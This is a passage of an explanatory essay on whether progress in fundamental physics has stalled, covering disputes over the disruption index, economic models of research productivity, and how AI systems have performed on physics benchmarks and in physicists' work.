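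*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average disruption score fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. Even on this measure, however, breakthroughs did not become rarer. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, but their share fell because the total number of papers grew rapidly.

### The missing references

If a paper has no references, B and R are both zero because later papers have no references of its to cite, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. An ordinary paper will therefore look revolutionary if the database has lost its reference list.

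Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this explains most of the trend. They found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the original charts, but they still counted in the averages. When Holst's team removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. The team also checked 100 papers and 100 patents that were recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

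Papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3 percent of the original data, but they add about 0.043 to the average score. That average is only about 0.04, so a small share of faulty records can change it a great deal.

In reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) challenged the critics' data. Holst's team had taken its 100 papers from a free database, SciSciNet, because the original one, Web of Science, is not open. Park's team found 48 of the 100 in Web of Science, which had correctly recorded the references for 45 of those. They also estimated that a fifth of the papers they could match in the critics' data were not research. The data included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books.

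Park and his co-authors then repeated the analysis with the critics' correction for papers without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this a large drop because it is close to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But the comparison also shows that the index picks out great work only weakly, since a Nobel-winning paper scores so low on a scale that runs up to 1.

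Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that "citation inflation" would lower the scores even if every record were correct. Scientists now publish more papers with longer reference lists, so more later papers will happen to cite something that a given paper also cited. If thirty more papers cite only the references of the paper in the example above, its score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, though the paper is no less original. After allowing for this, Petersen et al. found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

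Park, Leahey and Funk reply that many other studies support their finding. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they and two colleagues catalogue 105 studies and report that most found a decline, including some that used the wording of patents instead of citations. They also point out that Petersen's data start in 1995, after the steepest fall. But many of the 105 studies use the same databases and versions of the same index, so they could share the same errors. A few are weak evidence about science because they cover subjects such as Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints.

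*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title to say that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, told VUB (2026), his university's news service, that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking either. On the other side, Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the finding "holds every time". In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise. The most likely compromise is that faulty records exaggerated the original decline and that a smaller one remains.

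Even a real decline in disruption might not mean that discovery is slowing. The physicist Richard Easther argues in *The Disruptors* that neither relativity nor quantum mechanics fits the usual idea of disruption, because engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges and quantum mechanics had no earlier detailed theory of the atom to replace. Funk himself told Axios in *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) that he would prefer not to use the word "disruption", because some very important discoveries are not disruptive in this sense.

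### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling research productivity would apply to almost every science. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that every new researcher begins from nothing, so as a field's knowledge accumulates, its students have more to learn before they can add to it.

Jones argued that researchers respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly. Narrow specialists need one another's help, so they also work in larger teams. In American patent records, he found that inventors had become older at their first patent, switched fields less often and had more co-inventors. Longer training leaves less of a career for research, and a team of specialists may miss a connection that one person who knew both subjects would have seen.

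A scientific revolution can reduce how much new researchers have to learn. Heisenberg was 23 when he produced his version of quantum mechanics in 1925. Much of the older theory of the atom was no longer useful, so a young physicist could reach the frontier of research quickly. If physics has had no such revolution since the 1970s, its students have had to learn the old theories and what physicists have added to them since.

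Age may matter for other reasons too. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a 2026 study of 12.5 million scientists, which found that they became less likely to produce disruptive work as they aged. The paper each scientist cited most often usually dated from near the start of their career. On this account, attachment to what they learned when young holds older scientists back. But the study relies on the disputed disruption index, and Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject its approach for that reason in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

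AI could in principle escape the burden of knowledge. When a scientist dies, someone else has to spend decades learning the same things, but engineers can copy a trained AI model, with everything it has learned, in minutes. The same model can also cover many specialities.

### From harder ideas to AI

Charles Jones, a co-author of Bloom's paper and no relation to Benjamin, has worked out what harder ideas mean for future growth. A simplified version of his model is

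g = θS / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of knowledge, S is the number of researchers, A is the amount of existing knowledge, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research productivity is θ / A^β, so it falls as knowledge grows.

Growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If β is 3, which is roughly what the American figures imply, the number of researchers must grow by 6 percent a year for knowledge to grow by 2 percent.

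If the number of researchers stops rising, the growth rate after t years is

g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. From 2 percent a year, growth would fall to 0.5 percent after fifty years and to less than 0.3 percent after a hundred. People would keep making discoveries, but more and more slowly.

Countries have avoided this so far by educating more people and making a larger share of them researchers. That share cannot rise forever, so the number of researchers will eventually depend on the size of the population, and birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady without immigration. Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that living standards stop rising in models like this one if the population keeps shrinking.

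AI could make up for a shortage of researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat research as a collection of tasks. If machines take over more of these tasks each year, knowledge can keep growing at a steady rate even with a fixed number of people. If machines could do all of them, growth might accelerate dramatically. But if people still have to do even one essential task, that task limits how fast knowledge can grow.

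This is a good argument for using AI in research but a weaker one for hurrying, because the slowdown in the model takes decades and the world's research workforce is still growing. Charles Jones has also modelled the risk that AI causes human extinction, and that risk can outweigh the extra growth.

### The evidence on physics itself

Bloom and his co-authors did not measure fundamental physics, and it is hard to see how they could have. Their formula requires a quantity that grows by a percentage, such as transistors per chip or output per worker. Nobody knows what a 2 percent increase in the known laws of nature would be. A count of new laws would be so small that a single discovery would greatly change the result.

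The effort, at least, has clearly grown. James Chadwick announced the neutron in 1932 in a short paper he wrote alone. In 2015 the two main teams at the Large Hadron Collider published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. Many of them had built and run the detectors, so the long list reflects the size of the equipment as well as the difficulty of the ideas.

The disruption index gives conflicting results for physics. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* reports that the physical sciences had the largest percentage fall in the 2023 study, from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero. In a separate analysis of 461,359 papers from the American Physical Society's journals, Holst and his co-authors found that almost all the decline vanished once they removed the papers with a score of 1. But a 2026 study of 647,000 papers from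 the same society, listed in the catalogue by Park's group, found a steady decline from the 1940s onwards.

Those journals cover every branch of physics, so a change in the average could come entirely from fields such as the study of materials. A decline since the 1940s would also have continued while theorists were building the Standard Model, which means the index does not reflect one of the greatest advances in fundamental physics.

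Collison and Nielsen's survey is better evidence because physicists compared the discoveries directly. But it covers all Nobel-winning physics, including inventions, and its largest drop came in the 1940s, about thirty years before the claimed stall began. It supports the view that the 1910s to the 1930s were exceptional, but it provides very little evidence about the decades since the 1980s, when it ends.

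## Would greater intelligence get physics moving again?

Adding more physicists has evidently not been enough to keep new laws coming. Whether much greater intelligence would do better depends on why progress slowed, and people in this debate offer four main diagnoses:

- Physics has too little thinking power. The clues to better theories already exist, but nobody has managed to put them together. If so, superintelligence could find new laws quickly.
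- Physics has too little data. Theorists have plenty of ideas but cannot tell which are right. AI would then help mainly by improving experiments or speeding them up.
- Physicists have bad incentives. Hiring and funding reward safe or fashionable work. AI might explore the neglected ideas, but so might people if universities and funders changed their rules.
- Little remains that anyone can find. There may be few laws left, or the remaining ones may matter only in conditions that nobody can create or observe. Intelligence would then make little difference.

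More than one of these can be true, because dark matter and quantum gravity may be stuck for different reasons.

### The case for intelligence

Hassabis told the Academy of Achievement that he read Steven Weinberg's *Dreams of a Final Theory* in his late teens and noticed that "no one seemed to be making progress". He concluded that "maybe what was needed was more intelligence", and went into AI because he thought it would be more fruitful than becoming a physicist. He gave a similar account at a TED conference, where he said physicists had made little progress on the fundamental laws in the previous 20 or 30 years, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

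The book persuaded Hassabis that physics needed more intelligence, but Weinberg wrote it partly to argue for a bigger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider. This 87-kilometre ring in Texas would have reached about three times the energy of the LHC. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion.

Yudkowsky makes a more ambitious case, based on the limits of the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at about 150 metres a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second. He argues that the laws of physics allow a mind at least a million times faster than a human one. At a million times human speed, a mind would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. He thinks better software would probably matter even more than speed, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best design for general intelligence on its first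 try.

The history of physics gives this view some support. Einstein needed very little new data to find general relativity. He relied mainly on special relativity, on the long-known fact that all objects fall at the same rate, and on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and this discrepancy became one of the best pieces of evidence for general relativity.

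Theorists can also learn a lot just by requiring two good theories to be consistent with each other. In 1928 Paul Dirac combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, and his equation implied that there is a particle with the same mass as the electron and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found it four years later. Combining quantum theory with general relativity might lead to equally surprising predictions.

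Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a clever civilization could learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which form a picture. Three such pictures, ten years apart, are enough for them to work out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions of space.

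The story's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that inference has a limit, since one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But that limit is very high, because twenty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one possibility in a million.

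A company called Physical Superintelligence was founded on this hope. One of its founders announced it in a post called *Physical Superintelligence*, which gives its mission as "new physics, at scale". Its team of nearly 20 wants to build an AI system that does the work of a theorist, a computational physicist and an experimenter, and then turns discoveries into products.

The founder, who discloses a board seat and a financial interest, expects AI to revive physics whether it slowed because of "complexity, funding, politics, fashion, or other reasons". He skips the hardest question, which is why physics slowed. An AI that is very good at handling complexity may do nothing about a lack of funding. His examples of the golden age of physics are the transistor, nuclear energy and the laser. These inventions used known laws, so repeating that success would not necessarily end the stall.

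### The case for data

Amodei, who heads one of the largest AI companies, doubts that intelligence alone would do much for particle physics. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then considers the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter would help with a given task. Particle physicists, he writes, are already very ingenious and have many theories, but they "lack the data to choose between them". He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. His doubt is more credible because he has a strong incentive to promote AI.

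In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks diminishing returns will limit the effect. The objection matters less for particle physics than it might for other fields, because a much smarter mind would still have only the same measurements to work from.

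Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument in 2008. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them hard enough. *Think Twice*, an essay written in reply, quotes his claim that even if the smartest physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". That is too strong, since Einstein learned something new about Mercury from old observations. But Kelly also accepted that AI would speed up science and produce questions that no human would ask. His main claim was that experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks.

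The computational physicist who blogs as titotal tested Yudkowsky's falling apple in detail in 2023. Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other, but a webcam would show them falling side by side without moving closer. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force than another apple half a metre away. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed large lead balls and a delicate balance sealed off from draughts.

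Someone who saw only the apple would also have simpler explanations than gravity, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. In the post, titotal then reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

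titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would have it under consideration, and that much may be true. But a list of hypotheses is exactly what physicists already have for dark matter. What they need is a reason to believe one of them.

A good enough theory might give physicists a reason to believe it from existing data. The Standard Model contains about 25 numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. One is the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's, which is about 206.768 and known to roughly one part in 45 million. A theory that produced this number exactly, with nothing to adjust, would impress physicists without any new experiment. General relativity did something similar when it explained why Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century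 more than Newtonian gravity predicts.

Physicists would still have to rule out luck. In the early 1980s Yoshio Koide found a simple formula connecting the masses of the electron, the muon and the even heavier tau. It fits the measured masses to about one part in 100,000, and it agreed better with a later measurement of the tau's mass than with the one available when he proposed it. Forty years later, nobody knows whether the fit is a coincidence.

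The problem is worse with AI, because a machine that tries tens of millions of formulas could easily find one that matches the muon's mass by chance. In an article for Science 2.0, a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models adds that the answer may already have been in the training data. He would be more impressed if an AI published a precise prediction before anyone had measured the value.

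Amodei lists signs that a field would benefit from more intelligence. In biology, he points out, the same few people often make several major discoveries, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and many successful projects were small. The physics of Einstein's time fits this description well, but the big discoveries since the 1970s do not, because finding the Higgs boson or gravitational waves took large teams and huge new instruments. However, these signs can only be seen in discoveries that people have made, so they would not reveal any brilliant idea that physics has been missing for fifty years.

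### How much faster thinking would help

A simple calculation shows how much an unavoidable experiment can limit the gains from AI. Suppose that building and measuring take up a share m of a project's time, thinking takes up the rest, and AI makes the thinking s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (m + (1 − m)/s).

If building and measuring take 70 percent of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, thinking ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.37. Even infinitely fast thinking speeds it up by a factor of only 1.43, so a twenty-year project would still take fourteen years. Halving the time spent on building and measuring, with no change in thinking speed, would speed it up by a factor of 1.54.

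Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model in which a laboratory can take the money it saves when AI makes some tasks almost free and spend it on the others. When building and measuring take 70 percent of the budget, and AI does everything else at no cost, his formula for a typical field gives a factor of about 2. This is higher than the 1.43 from Amdahl's law because Jones assumes that money can speed up the slow tasks.

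Jones finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how clever it is. In one of his examples, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If they also took over 90 percent of the work that human researchers do now, the factor would be 225. But that would require accelerators and telescopes to become infinitely productive too, and Jones names particle physics as a field that may speed up only modestly even with superintelligence. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking. Theoretical physicists might see similar gains in the mathematical part of their work.

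### The next collider

Particle physicists may wait a long time for their next big machine. CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring near Geneva about 91 kilometres around. Its 2025 feasibility study estimated that the first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. CERN's member states expect to decide around 2028, and the machine could start in the late 2040s. It would collide electrons with positrons, mainly to study the Higgs boson and other known particles far more precisely. In the 2070s, a second machine in the same tunnel would collide protons at about six times the energy of the LHC. China has planned a similar, less expensive ring, but its government left it out of its plan for 2026 to 2030.

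To a mind a million times faster than ours, a twenty-year wait for a collider would feel like twenty million years. Much of the delay would remain even if physicists had more ideas, because CERN plans to run the LHC until about 2041, its members can pay only so much each year, and a tunnel under two countries takes time to approve and dig.

The new collider might not find a new law either. Physicists could be sure the LHC would find the Higgs boson or a substitute for it, but they have no such guarantee for the next machine. More data will end the stall only if it includes the right data, and choosing what to measure depends partly on intelligence.

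### Better experiments

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a more intelligent physicist might be able to skip some of them. If people would need to run ten experiments one after another to get an answer, and an AI would need only two of the same length, the AI would get the answer in a fifth of the time without speeding up any single experiment.

Physicists have already found ingenious ways to test some theories without a bigger collider. In 2023 a team at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, looked for a slight unevenness in the electron's electric charge, which some theories with new heavy particles predict. The experiment fits in a laboratory but is sensitive to some particles too heavy for the LHC to produce. Super-Kamiokande's search for proton decay has likewise tested theories about energies far beyond the reach of any planned collider. Neither search found the predicted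 effect, so better design does not guarantee a discovery, but both searches weaken Kelly's claim that physicists would learn nothing without a collider.

The Science 2.0 physicist proposes using AI to plan this kind of work. The AI would check each new theory for consistency and against existing observations, using the raw data wherever possible. It would then work out how to distinguish the surviving theories, starting with experiments that an ordinary university laboratory could do. This seems the most plausible way for AI to help soon, because it uses thinking to get better data.

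Old data may contain surprises too. In 2007 astronomers discovered fast radio bursts, very short flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies, in telescope recordings from six years earlier. AI could search such archives far more thoroughly than people can. But archives contain only what somebody decided to keep. The LHC produces up to about a billion proton collisions a second, and its largest experiments each keep a few thousand at most. If their selection rules threw away the evidence of a new particle, no later analysis can recover it. AI might still help write better rules for future collisions.

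Cheaper accelerators would make a bigger difference. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley Lab used a laser and a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to accelerate electrons to 7.8 billion electronvolts within 20 centimetres. A conventional accelerator needs a few hundred metres for that. Nobody can yet make such beams good enough for a large collider, but a very capable AI might make real progress on this engineering problem.

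AI might also speed up construction. *Think Twice* notes that research went much faster during the Second World War, even though experiments still took time. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission. But the Manhattan Project also employed more than 100,000 people, so its speed reflects money and labour as much as intelligence. The best version of this reply is that AI could make colliders easier to afford. If AI and robots made the economy ten times larger, a collider that costs 15 billion francs would be as easy to afford as one that costs 1.5 billion now.

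Amodei expects something like this. He thinks many other limits will at first restrict what intelligence can achieve, but that it will increasingly be used to get around them, for instance by building the bigger accelerator. This is reasonable, but it makes the time saved hard to estimate. New theories might arrive within months of superintelligence, while the evidence for them might not arrive until decades later.

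### Incentives

Smolin and Hossenfelder blame the stall largely on how physicists choose what to work on. Yudkowsky has a similar complaint about academia in general. He says most researchers never seriously consider working on an important problem because it does not give them an 80 percent chance of another publication in the next three months.

Bad incentives probably delayed the first test of Bell's theorem by several years. In 1964 John Bell proved that an experiment could test whether distant particles are connected in the strange way quantum mechanics implies. The experiment didn't require a genius or a huge budget, but most physicists thought such questions were philosophy, and some warned young colleagues that they would ruin their careers. John Clauser did the first test in 1972 with borrowed and salvaged equipment, and then could not find a job as a professor. He shared a Nobel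 Prize for the work fifty years later.

An AI has no career to protect and could work on a thousand unpopular ideas at once. But people would still decide which questions to give it and which of its proposals to test. If they trained it on the published literature and rewarded it for answers that physicists like, it might favor the same fashionable ideas. Universities and funding agencies could support more unusual work without waiting for AI.

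### Laws that nobody can test

In *A conversation with Claude*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that AI will face some of the same limits as human scientists. When data is scarce, both can offer only conjectures and ideas for getting more data, and AI cannot go much further in areas where people have already found most of what there is to know. But he expects AI to find useful patterns too complicated for people to understand, especially in fields such as biology and materials science. That ability seems less likely to help with fundamental physics, where the known laws fit into a few short equations.

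Dark matter and dark energy show that physicists still have things to discover, but it is less clear that they can find the answers. If dark matter interacts only through gravity, for example, today's kinds of detectors will never find a particle of it.

Quantum gravity may be even harder to test. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong near the Planck energy, which is about 900 trillion times the energy of a collision at the LHC. With magnets of a given strength, the energy a ring can reach is proportional to its size, so a ring that used the LHC's magnets would have to be roughly 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy.

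Even that is too optimistic, because the protons would radiate away their energy long before they reached the target. With magnets a thousand times stronger, the ring would still be two and a half light-years around. A straight accelerator with the same energy gain per metre as the one at Berkeley Lab would need to be about 30 light-years long.

Nature sometimes provides a way around this. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that light's speed depends very slightly on its energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded gamma rays of very different energies from an explosion more than seven billion light-years away. They arrived within about a second of one another, which ruled out the simplest version of this effect even if it becomes strong only at the Planck energy. The test required a good idea and a telescope built mainly for other purposes. A superintelligence might think of many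 more such tests, but nobody knows how many exist.

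## What has AI done for physics so far?

No AI result has yet changed what physicists know about the fundamental laws. But by late 2026 the best AI systems could do many of the calculations that theoretical physicists spend their time on, often much faster than people and sometimes more accurately. How much this helps depends on how much of the stall comes from a shortage of calculation.

Physicists have long used simpler kinds of AI. United Daily News' *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* mentions neural networks and data mining, which help physicists sort through large amounts of data. Newer systems use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including much of the physics literature.

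### Research problems with known answers

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, wanted to test AI on problems it could not have seen online. He and his colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply with unpublished answers, and collected 50. A typical problem would take a leading expert in that speciality up to about a day without AI, and other physicists much longer.

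Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, describe how five AI agents did on these problems. An agent here is a language model with tools, so it can write and run computer code as well as produce text. The team ran each agent once with access to the web and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
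| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra cost about $2.40 per correct answer with web access. Most agents did nearly as well without it, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers, so they had probably memorised much of the literature.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra at first scored nearly 90 percent and seemed to have missed several more problems. When the team gave it the experts' answers and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in the experts' work. The experts agreed and corrected their answers. The team rechecked only the answers that differed from Astra's, which could not have lowered its score, but the mistakes were real, and specialists had made them in their own field.

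Half of the problems come from areas close to fundamental physics, such as quantum field theory, gravity and cosmology. One is to calculate how often axions, hypothetical particles that might be dark matter, would turn into light inside a solid. A physicist could use the answer to predict what a detector would record if axions exist, but the answer is not evidence that they do. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means applying known methods to a new case.

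The only problem Astra missed with web access reversed the usual task, giving a curve and asking for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either. Finding a law that fits the data is much closer to what fundamental physics needs. But the question also involved some wordplay, and a single odd question is very little evidence about what AI cannot do.

Each agent was run only once, so its score could be a few points too high or too low by luck. Some contributors had also used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to the companies that train the models. Still, it would be hard to explain a score of 49 out of 50 by luck or leaked answers. Raju told Understanding AI that he won't make a second version, because the experts had already given him the hardest problems they could.

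### Correcting the older tests

Other tests had suggested that AI was bad at advanced physics. More than 50 physicists wrote problems for one of them, CritPt, to match the work of a capable graduate student starting a project. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1 percent on it. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, scored only 32.3 percent.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, asked physicists to review the apparent mistakes on CritPt and five other physics tests (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was defective, and in the other 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One question, for example, asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and got no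 credit, although this equals the official answer, √6P/18.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on CritPt. Nobody should subtract the old score from this one, because the two differ in several ways:

- The old score covers 70 problems. The Yale team had the experts to check only 56 and kept 54 of them, some with clearer wording.
- The old score averages five attempts at each problem and the new one averages four.
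- CritPt's official answers are secret, so the Yale physicists worked out their own and used a different grading program.

But the change of questions cannot explain most of the rise. A score of 32.3 percent on 70 problems is about 23 correct answers. Even if all 23 were among the 56 problems the team checked, the old score on those 56 would be only about 40 percent. The Yale team's marking gave 82.6 percent on the same 56 with their wording unchanged. Either the original marking rejected many correct answers or the new marking accepts wrong ones. The team's findings on the other tests make the first explanation more likely, but someone would have to compare the two sets of answers to be sure.

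The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports an even bigger jump, from about 32 to 94.4 percent, although it warns against comparing the two directly. For the higher figure, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. This is a generous standard for research, where a physicist may not know which of the four answers is right.

The remaining mistakes often came from misreading the question or misjudging when a result applies. In one problem, the model correctly found three numbers but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In another, it copied a minus sign in most of its attempts from a paper about a related but different quantity.

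Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but they made much less progress on the physics problems and did not fully solve any of them. This small trial is more relevant to the stall than any of the test scores, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

Researchers are now building harder tests. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics whose proposed solutions would be fairly easy to check. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce published results and then work out what happens under different theoretical conditions. The models' remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

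### How physicists use AI

Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, runs many AI agents in parallel. In an October interview with Understanding AI, he counted 20 sessions open on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem. He has also written about this work in Anthropic's *vibe physics*. Schwartz thinks AI that can do a whole research project is not far off, but he doubts that developers can skip the intermediate steps and suggests that language models may first "need to go to graduate school".

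Andreas Karch, at the University of Texas at Austin, uses Astra to look for mistakes in his old papers. He sends it about one paper a day, and it returns comments on almost all of them. Karch wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's test, so he has good reason to check. Checking published papers may be one of the most useful things AI does for theorists, because other people build on those papers and rarely repeat the calculations in them.

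Juan Maldacena, whose work on gravity and quantum theory came up earlier, uses AI to search the literature and do some calculations. He says physicists find it helpful with calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". He thanked OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026, and Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers.

Some of these physicists have ties to AI companies. Anthropic pays for Schwartz's agents, and OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription. Companies are also likely to choose enthusiasts for such offers, so these physicists' accounts may not be typical. But their accounts agree with the test results, and the physicists describe specific tasks that other people can try.

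AI has also started to run a few experiments. In a laboratory at Yale, Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. The News International reports that it can do a week of human work in one night. If machines can control every part of an experiment, AI can speed up the measuring as well as the thinking, which matters because a lack of data limits progress. Particle colliders and underground dark matter detectors are much harder to automate.

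### The gluon formula

The best-known new result in physics from a language model is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil published it in February 2026 as *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. An amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate the probability of a particular collision outcome.

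A gluon can spin in two ways relative to its direction of motion. Textbooks give a simple argument that, in the first approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon spins one way and the rest spin the other way. The five authors found that this argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

They then worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions quickly became very long. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it against conditions that any correct amplitude must satisfy. Lupsasca and Weil worked for OpenAI, but the formula is public and any specialist can check it.

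The model contributed a real idea by guessing a general formula from a few examples. People chose the problem and noticed the gap in the textbook argument. The special alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider could produce it. The formula is a new consequence of the strong-force equations that theorists found in 1973 and doesn't change them.

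According to Mint, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had extended an existing line of calculations about how certain particles interact. Chandra and colleagues list this among the mathematically well-defined problems that AI agents have solved on their own, but they say agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

### Deciding what to calculate

Daniel Harlow, a theorist at MIT, gets less out of AI than Schwartz does. He told Understanding AI that most of the work in his area is "figuring out what to do", and that he is about 95 percent done by the time he has a calculation to perform. If that estimate is right, doing his calculations instantly would save him only about 5 percent of his time. He does find AI useful for learning about areas of physics far from his own and borrowing their ideas.

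Raju thinks AI agents lack scientific taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Raju and their colleagues write that agents asked to invent new problems tend to concentrate on details that a person might find uninteresting. They also write that a good physicist who gets stuck can switch to an easier problem that is just as interesting, but the agents they have used are not good at this. They base these claims on their own experience and conversations, and they accept that other researchers may have seen something different.

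John Sous, a physicist who co-led the Yale study, makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he told The News International that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. He thinks it is unclear whether AI can do the whole job.

People have made claims like this before and been wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, has heard colleagues doubt that AI can build new mathematical theories. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he replies that people first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but would never do research. This is a good reason not to treat taste as a permanent barrier, but it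 doesn't show that AI has taste now. Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity from what people knew in 1910 would be a better way to find out.

Woit is unimpressed for a different reason. In *Some Notes on AI*, he writes that much research in fundamental theory consists of increasingly irrelevant calculations, which he expects AI will soon do better than people. If Woit is right about the field, faster calculation could produce many correct results without bringing anyone closer to a new law.

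### More papers and fewer topics

From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30 percent more papers to the high-energy theory category of arXiv, the website where they post new work, than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent, according to Understanding AI. AI is the obvious explanation, though some of the growth may have other causes.

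Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably scientifically solid. Nobody knows for sure, because nobody has time to read them all. Aaronson compares them to an endless buffet, where even the best food is no use to someone who is already full. Aron Wall, a physicist at Syracuse University who consults for Anthropic, usually reads only the papers that other people tell him about. That saves time, but a good idea from someone with few contacts could easily go unread.

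AI can do some of the checking, as it does for Karch. If Raju is right about taste, it is less able to identify which of a thousand correct papers matter. People's attention could then become the bottleneck in theoretical physics.

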